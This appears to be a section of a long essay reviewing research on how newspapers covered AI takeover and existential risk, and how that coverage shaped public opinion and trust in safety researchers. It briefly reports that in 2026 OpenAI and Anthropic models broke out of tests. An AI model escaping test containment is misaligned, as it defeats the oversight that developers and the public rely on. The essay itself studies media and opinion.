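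The one-vote rule distorts the trend less. If readers ticked the box by mistake at a steady rate, the mistakes would have raised the share about as much in 1988 as in 2015, and the real increase would be steeper than the reported one. Longer articles could have had the opposite effect, because Fast and Horvitz counted an article if a single paragraph had the label, and a longer article gives readers more chances to tick a box by mistake. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) reports that articles about AI grew about 39 per cent longer between 2010 and 2020.

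Fast and Horvitz also trained software on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI. Between 2010 and 2015, talk of losing control of AI became more common there too. This makes it less likely that the increase merely reflected the choices of one newspaper's editors, although Reddit users may have been discussing the same news stories.

### What deep learning changed

Researchers agree that AI coverage grew quickly in the 2010s but disagree about when the growth began. Fast and Horvitz date it to late 2009, whereas most of the studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed put it between 2014 and 2016. Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and Gizmodo. The number of articles per year nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then declined.

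In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) searched 47 American and British news outlets and found 163 per cent more articles on AI and algorithms in 2019 than in 2015. The number of articles on art, culture and the economy stayed fairly stable, so the increase was not simply due to the outlets publishing more articles overall.

Deep learning is the obvious explanation for the growth in coverage, because it gave reporters working products to write about. But the famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 came during the same period, and article counts cannot separate the two effects. Nguyen and Hekman found that before about 2013, AI appeared in the news mostly as a research subject or a cultural idea. It then spread to stories about hospitals, cars, weapons and government, and the number of articles on governing AI rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

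A change of vocabulary probably also explains some of the growth. Crépel and Cardon point out that AI researchers once excluded neural networks from their field, and that people began to call them AI again when the networks started to work well. An article about speech recognition might not have contained the words "artificial intelligence" in 2005 but could easily have done so in 2016. A researcher searching for those words would count the later article as new interest in AI.

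In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) analysed 399 articles about AI published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the main topic in 35 per cent of the articles and science and technology in 24 per cent. Just over half of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and just under half mentioned a risk.

"Threat" was the main topic of only 34 articles, or 8.5 per cent, and some of those may have been about dangers other than takeover. The proportion of articles that discussed a threat peaked in 2018. Negative articles also became more common as coverage grew. About two-thirds of the articles in the pool that Chuan and colleagues sampled from were in *The New York Times*, so their results are not fully independent of Fast and Horvitz's.

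The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. The newspapers were more specific about job losses, privacy, misuse, ethical problems and the technology's shortcomings than about any benefit, but they were vague about threats to human existence. So years before the extinction statement of 2023, reporters were already leaving out how a catastrophe might happen. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had described possible routes to a takeover in detail by 2014, though some vagueness about the future is understandable.

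Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort their articles into 14 groups by the words they contained, and none of the groups was about takeover. They also searched for references to biased data, surveillance, false information, and cybercrime or cyberwar. At least one of these four risks appeared in 1,761 articles, or 57 per cent (they give the figure as 54.9). They did not search for loss of control, so its absence from their results is not evidence that newspapers ignored it. Some takeover stories may be in the largest group, "Robots in Culture", whose typical words included "robot", "science", "fiction" and "story".

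### Prophecy about robots, criticism of algorithms

Crépel and Cardon were interested only in negative coverage. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand, trained a program to recognise the critical ones and applied it to 29,342 articles from 2015 to 2019. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, but "Need a lawyer? There's an algorithm for that" did not. The program marked 7.1 per cent of the articles as critical, and this share stayed fairly stable over the five years.

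They then grouped the 2,091 critical articles by the words that appeared together in their sentences. The largest group (22 per cent) concerned web algorithms, such as those that recommend YouTube videos. The next largest (18 per cent) concerned the future of AI and included an *Express* story from April 2016 whose headline began "End of Humanity?" Other large groups dealt with job automation (14 per cent), killer robots (11 per cent) and facial recognition (10 per cent).

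Crépel and Cardon divided the articles into two halves, one about robots and one about algorithms, and found that journalists used very different language in each.

| | Robots (53% of critical articles) | Algorithms (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | "Humans", "humankind", workers | Users, children, women, black people |
| What the machine does | Destroys, enslaves, replaces | Censors, spies, discriminates |
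| Companies | Seldom central to the story | Facebook, Google, Amazon and others |

Articles about robots also looked decades or centuries ahead. Crépel and Cardon call this style "prophecy" and the style of critical articles about algorithms "critique". They think the critical articles were much closer to what machine learning could do.

The contrast helps explain why reporters found takeover hard to investigate. They could examine the past decisions of a program used in criminal courts to see whether it was unfair to black defendants, but they had no way to check a claim about the next century. "Prophecy" is a loaded word for this half of the coverage, though, because it suggests the warnings had no reasoning behind them. Crépel and Cardon sorted articles by vocabulary, so a careful explanation of why a machine might resist being switched off could be grouped with the *Express* story.

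The division has also become dated. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken out of tests, reporters could write about a loss of control that had already happened and name the companies responsible.

Eighteen per cent of the critical articles, or only 1.3 per cent of all the articles Crépel and Cardon collected, were about the future of AI. Not all of these concerned takeover. One was a *Guardian* story about a historian's prediction that AI would create a "useless class" of people. However, the program classified articles by their headlines, so it missed any warning in an article with a neutral headline.

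Scholars, like journalists, can confuse one warning with another. The English abstract of the study *Robots vs algorithms* describes a 2015 open letter signed by Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky as a warning of existential risks. That year's two well-known open letters were about research priorities and autonomous weapons, and neither fits this description.

### A cold controversy in Canada

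In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) asked why news coverage conveyed so little of the controversy over AI that they saw in research and policy debates. They interviewed French- and English-speaking journalists in Canada and used software to find the main topics in five major newspapers. They concluded that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments had helped promote the country's AI industry, a process they call "freezing out" because it cools debate about a technology's merits.

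The idea is useful because counts of alarming articles don't show what newspapers left out. But it is hard to test. A newspaper may report little controversy because its routines discourage such reporting, or because few of its usual sources disagree, as in Canada before Hinton and Bengio became alarmed.

### Was the press biased against AI?

In a 2020 paper, Garvey and Maskal tested the claim that journalists were biased against AI. They used sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative a text is. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in *New York Times* coverage between 1956 and 2018, or in a broader sample covering three months of 2017 and 2018.

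Nguyen and Hekman also measured sentiment and found that coverage became more critical between 2010 and 2021. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* were slightly more negative on average than *Wired* and Gizmodo. Most of the research that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed described the overall framing of AI as positive. This is compatible with Nguyen and Hekman's finding, because coverage can grow more critical and still be favourable or neutral on balance.

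Sentiment is a poor guide to alarm about takeover, though. A program that scores words might rate "a brilliant, efficient machine could win control of the world" as positive. It might rate an article about AI that detects cancer as negative because it is full of words about disease. Fast and Horvitz used human readers to judge whether articles were optimistic or pessimistic because, they wrote, traditional sentiment analysis does not capture this. Even so, only 70 per cent of their readers agreed on which articles were optimistic and which were pessimistic.

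These studies give little support to the complaint that the press was hostile to AI in general, but they do not contradict the complaint that particular stories about takeover were lurid. A newspaper that printed ten positive articles about new products and one with a picture of the Terminator would still have a positive average tone.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used 18 news websites that did not require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, so the sample leaves out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

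The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold increase in their abstract, but only some of the websites increased their coverage that much, including the five based in India. Even sixfold may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google after the period had ended, and they note that Google may favour recent pages.

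To measure danger in the coverage, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels each sentence with the kinds of situation it describes, such as a warning, a theft or an attack. Linguists call these kinds of situation semantic frames, which are much narrower than the news frames Entman described. The researchers chose 19 semantic frames related to danger and searched for them in sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with at least one match rose from 37.7 per cent to 44.8 per cent.

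Some of this rise may have occurred because the average article also mentioned AI about a third more often after the release, which gave it more chances to mention danger. But danger-related situations also rose as a share of everything the software labelled, a measure that avoids this problem, from 1.76 per cent before the release to 2.19 per cent afterwards, so the language did become somewhat more fearful. Warnings increased the most, tripling as a share of all the labels.

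An article can use danger language without presenting AI as the danger, for example when it describes a program that catches thieves. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. Before ChatGPT's release, one reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences and the other in 31 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 67.5 per cent. They changed much more than the share of articles using danger language did, which suggests that ChatGPT's arrival affected what people feared more than how often journalists used the language of fear.

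Much of the new fear had little to do with takeover. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to two kinds of sentence. The first concerned particular abuses that programs able to write fluent text make easier, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. The second mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them, and its share roughly doubled for both readers, to between 28 and 31 per cent. Some of these vague sentences may have been about takeover, but people following the news could just as well have taken them to mean job losses.

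The best indicator of takeover coverage in this study is the number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. That number rose from 15 to 100, so someone who read a general news website would have come across the idea nearly seven times as often, but its share of AI articles stayed at about 1.9 per cent. AGI is only a rough proxy, because a journalist can describe a takeover without using the term, or use it when reporting a company's business plans.

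The study cannot show how much of the change ChatGPT caused. The second six months also included the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, and ended the day after the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about cause. A monthly breakdown of the danger sentences might have shown whether fear rose in December, when people first tried the chatbot, or in the spring, when famous scientists began to warn about it.

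Roe and Perkins studied part of the same period, analysing 671 British headlines that mentioned ChatGPT and AI between January and May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues say the study found a general effort to demystify the technology, so many editors were apparently explaining AI as well as raising the alarm about it. However, headlines can exaggerate their articles, as several did in 2015, or omit a warning that the reporter placed near the end.

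### Extinction among other harms

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has the most direct count of existential risk in news coverage. Its three researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, list every harm each article reported. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, then sorted the harms into categories.

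| Type of risk | Share of articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

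The existential category is close to takeover, since it covers loss of control and misaligned systems as well as extinction. It made up 7.2 per cent of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, or about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 AI articles.

GPT-4o also made mistakes, choosing a plainly wrong category for about 15 per cent of the 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had categorised by hand. The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found themselves. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

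Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of the articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-wing ones. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and least common in Africa. These gaps are small, and some of the groups compared are also small, such as the 25 articles from right-wing outlets in Asia.

Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 per cent of the articles that reported a harm, and economic risks in about 25 per cent. Each received more coverage than existential risk, even in the years when extinction made headlines, so coverage of extinction clearly did not push the other harms out of the news. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms might still reply that privacy would have received even more attention without the warnings, or that what mattered was the attention of ministers. Of the harms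 in the table, environmental damage could most fairly be called neglected.

The same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, asked a similar question about six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They did not report existential risk separately, because they used a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that puts dangerous AI and incompetent AI in one category, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". About 20 per cent of the American articles that reported a harm fell into that category.

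Allaham and colleagues observed that left-wing American outlets used this category mainly for weaknesses, such as a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction. They support this with a few quotations rather than a count. Still, their observation shows that the 20 per cent figure could badly mislead readers, because it combines fear that AI will become too capable with complaints that it is not capable enough.

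### Why the counts differ

The table shows the result in each study that comes closest to takeover.

| Study | Coverage | What comes closest to takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *The New York Times*, 1986 to 2016 | Mentions of losing control of AI | 231 in thirty years |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five American newspapers, 2009 to 2018 | Articles mainly about a threat | 8.5% |
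| Crépel and Cardon | 47 American and British outlets, 2015 to 2019 | Articles about the future of AI with critical headlines | 1.3% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news websites, 2022 to 2023 | Articles that mention AGI | 1.9% |
| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | Outlets in 27 countries, 2022 to 2024 | Articles that report an existential risk | About 2.8% |

The percentages can't be combined to show a trend. Chuan's figure is the highest, probably because "threat" was a broad label and the sample included only articles with the full phrase "artificial intelligence". Crépel and Cardon's is the lowest, because an article needed a critical headline to qualify and their search also included everything about algorithms. If all the researchers had coded the same articles, much of the gap between the figures might have disappeared.

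The results also depend on what each study counted. An article with one paragraph about takeover and 30 about chatbots would count fully in the 27-country study, but Chuan's coders would not class it as a threat article. Horváthová found that most of the relevant British articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. Takeover therefore probably made up an even smaller share of the words newspapers printed about AI than of the articles.

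Measures of danger in general give much higher figures, which people sometimes quote as though they were about doom. Ryazanov's 44.8 per cent includes stories about theft, and Nguyen and Hekman's 57 per cent includes stories about biased data, so neither figure is evidence that newspapers were preoccupied with takeover.

All these studies give a front-page story the same weight as a short item in the business section. This makes takeover look less prominent than it was, because the warnings by Hawking, Hinton and the signatories of the extinction statement received unusually prominent coverage. The counts also end in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned. In September 2026 takeover may have had a much larger share of AI coverage than any of these researchers found, at least for a few weeks.

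## What the coverage did to readers and to researchers' credibility

Only a few per cent of newspapers' AI coverage was about takeover, but a rare story can still change minds if it is frightening enough. Experiments are the best way to test whether such stories do, because researchers can show a story to some people and not to others. Polls go back further and cover the general public, but pollsters cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of other events at the time.

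### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

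Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
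| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

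A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if all 69 hypotheses were false.

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably make present harms seem less serious. Only the second experiment supports the critics, with a drop of 0.42 that narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment did not reproduce that drop, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The difference might be due to chance or to nationality, since half of the participants in the second experiment were British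 and everyone in the third was American.

In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people were "much more worried about present risks". But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Some of them were probably imagining something milder than an existential catastrophe, since anyone who took the term literally would almost certainly rate it worse than biased decisions.

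The experiments also tested only a few minutes of reading by people paid to take surveys online. Months of front-page stories might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both.

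### Before and after a single story

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed each of 350 American adults one of seven real news articles and videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The first column of figures shows the share who put AI on their list, or ranked it higher, only after seeing the item.

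| Item | More aware of AI | Rise in average estimate, in percentage points | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI from "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 | 1.3 |
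| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's essay raised readers' estimates of the likelihood of extinction the most, although some of his allies had feared it would damage the field's credibility. The Observatory did not ask whether readers trusted him, so the essay could have done both. Barten, who founded the Observatory, co-wrote one of the least effective items, which suggests the organisation did not rig the test in its own favour.

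The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. But the items also differed in speaker, length and argument, and the Fox video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did.

Groups of 50 are too small for such comparisons. The difference between 52 and 48 per cent is two people, and each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even the gap between 48 and 30 per cent could be due to chance.

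The lack of a control group is a worse problem. Participants answered a question about extinction, saw an item about AI and then answered the same question again. Some would have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and almost anything about AI would have reminded participants to list it. If another group had read about volcanoes instead, the Observatory could have seen how much answers change without a warning about AI.

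The survey at Harvard in March 2026 has the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among 89 people rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. If news stories work the same way, a reader's first encounter with the argument affects their estimate much more than later ones.

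### Students who already pictured robots

In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) had 176 students each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version used a "social progress" frame, describing benefits such as better medical treatment. Another used a "Pandora's box" frame, a label for stories about technology running out of control. The third used both frames and the fourth used neither.

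The frames changed almost nothing. Students' fear of AI, their view of its safety and their opinion of its effect on society did not differ measurably between versions. The only significant result was that the two frames together made students more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers had made the article more credible. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the thesis tested three effects on each of 12 outcomes, and about two of those 36 tests would normally be significant by chance.

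The "Pandora's box" version warned that insurers might raise the fees of depressed customers and that employers might reprimand bored staff, but it did not mention takeover. Yet when Obozintsev asked what AI brought to mind, most students described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. One wrote "Robot apocalypse," and another thought of "how they may take over the world someday". If readers already think of AI this way, one more article may add little to that impression.

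### Messages and messengers

Campaigners have tested which warnings move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members registered their reactions as they heard each message. The firm recommended starting with present problems such as jobs and data centres, then discussing the OpenAI model that had escaped its test, and leaving catastrophe until last. Journalists have often opened with extinction and then turned to jobs. These tests measure what motivates people, not whether the warnings are correct.

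None of these experiments attributed the same warning to different people. Such a test would be easy to run, since editors in 2023 attributed one 22-word statement to "scientists", "experts" and "industry leaders". Researchers could add a fourth version attributed to a former employee such as Jacob Coxon, show each version to a different group, and ask how much readers believe it. The Observatory's results can't replace this test, because Russell and Hinton appeared in different outlets and said different things.

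### What the polls show

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. YouGov (2023) reports both sets of answers, and YouGov (2025) gives two later figures.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | In the news beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | The letter calling for a six-month pause |
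| November 2023 | 43% | Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit |
| March 2025 | 37% | The Paris summit, where JD Vance set safety aside |
| June 2025 | 43% | The scenario *AI 2027* |

Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement brought takeover more attention than ever, but Americans were no more concerned afterward than they had been in April, when the pause letter may already have raised concern. In Britain, where YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years, YouGov (2023) found a 10-percentage-point jump in the share of people who named AI. It mentioned both ChatGPT and the headlines about extinction as background, but the two came too close together to separate their effects.

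Since then, Americans have divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The lack of any rise among conservatives suggests that coverage did not simply frighten everyone who saw it.

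YouGov recruits respondents from people who sign up to take surveys, which can bias the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore compared five surveys that had chosen people at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 per cent were more excited, a ratio of over five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. Pew did its interviews in June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins and before Coxon resigned, so coverage of those events cannot explain the change. Worry about losing jobs probably explains some of it, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that this worry was growing too.

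Three weeks after the resignation, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that they were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording helps to explain the high figure, as it is easier to be concerned about what AI could do than about what it will do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had been 55 per cent in March, so the most intense coverage yet had no visible effect on that opinion. Asked to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

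One poll also suggests that warnings about AI persuaded many more people than they mobilised. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first.

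### Why a trend is weak evidence

Before seeing any news item, 6.9 per cent of the Observatory's participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction. In April 2023, 12.3 per cent did. The Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT might be responsible for the rise. At least 80 per cent of the April participants knew of ChatGPT, but some may have become worried by using it rather than reading about it. The two surveys also had different participants.

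The same problem affects the larger polls. Between 2021 and 2026 Americans saw AI enter their workplaces and heard about data centres raising electricity bills. Editors also respond to readers, so public worry may have caused some of the coverage. The poll question can change too, as when Pew dropped an introductory definition of AI that it had used in 2021.

One way round this is to compare people who follow different news. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) did so with a random panel of American adults. Media habits and political ideology together accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, but only 7 per cent for AI scientists in 2025. This suggests that people's choice of outlet had little to do with their views of AI scientists. However, the panel members had described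 their media habits in March 2023, nearly two years earlier, and this kind of survey would miss any effect that coverage had on everyone equally.

### What the public thinks of the researchers

Most people never meet a safety researcher. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a study of other sciences, Americans learn about scientists mainly from the news and films, and many cannot name a living scientist. Coverage could therefore strongly affect how credible safety researchers seem.

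In the nearest measurement, by Walter and colleagues, Americans in 2025 rated AI scientists 2.97 for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence ratings was smaller, at 3.65 against 3.91. AI scientists' lowest rating, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences. Overall ratings barely changed between February 2024 and February 2025.

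These marks may be a poor measure of trust in safety researchers, because "AI scientists" also describes the people who build the systems. Someone who distrusts the builders might trust Yoshua Bengio more for criticising them. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, though one in five people trusted nobody. The institute campaigns alongside such researchers, but other polls also show that the public is wary of companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

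When reporters in 2023 presented the extinction statement as a warning from industry, they attributed it to people the public may have found less credible than professors. Suspicion of industry's motives persisted into 2026, when Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the CEOs' warnings "part fundraising" and "a little part ego". The article added that the CEOs might simply be honest.

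Opponents have turned "doomer" from a joke into an accusation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, who had left the White House and launched a political fund, blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's home. Both men treated the warnings as influential rather than silly. Neither offered evidence of how the label affects public opinion of safety researchers.

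These surveys show that researchers outside companies had a fairly good reputation at the start of autumn 2026. None of them measured trust in safety researchers before and after a wave of coverage, so they don't show whether a decade of headlines had improved or damaged that reputation.

### Colleagues who disagreed

Some scientists were openly contemptuous of the warnings even at the height of the 2023 coverage. *Big bang, low bar*, a commentary on how public debate handles risk, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A week after the editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

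Some people in the field apparently expected such a reception and kept quiet. Dan Hendrycks in 2023 and Coxon in 2026 said that industry leaders voiced more fear in private than in public. Both men were trying to spread the alarm, so they had reason to suggest that more people shared it than admitted it. Speaking out did not stop the most eminent scientists from being honoured. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, 17 months after leaving Google, though he won it for his early work on neural networks.

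Colleagues may also reject the argument without knowing it well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research ideas were also the least concerned. Ignorance might cause the lack of concern, but an expert who finds takeover implausible also has little reason to read about it. Asked for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that people wrongly rule it out as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". These answers are about the argument and do not show whether the experts thought less of colleagues who made it.

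### Access to officials

Safety researchers gained access to governments while *Nature* and the *Post* were dismissing their concerns. In July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Big bang, low bar* points out that by the end of the year officials had discussed existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street, and that the subject had reached the European Parliament.

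An invitation to testify is modest evidence of credibility, because committees choose witnesses to represent opposing views, but a government appointment is better evidence. Britain put Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, in charge of its AI taskforce, and governments chose Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. Both appointments followed the coverage of spring 2023, but both men also had qualifications unrelated to it.

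Access has since depended heavily on who is in office. The stories about donors and fellowships gave hostile politicians a reason to treat safety researchers as lobbyists, and Sacks made that charge while advising President Donald Trump.
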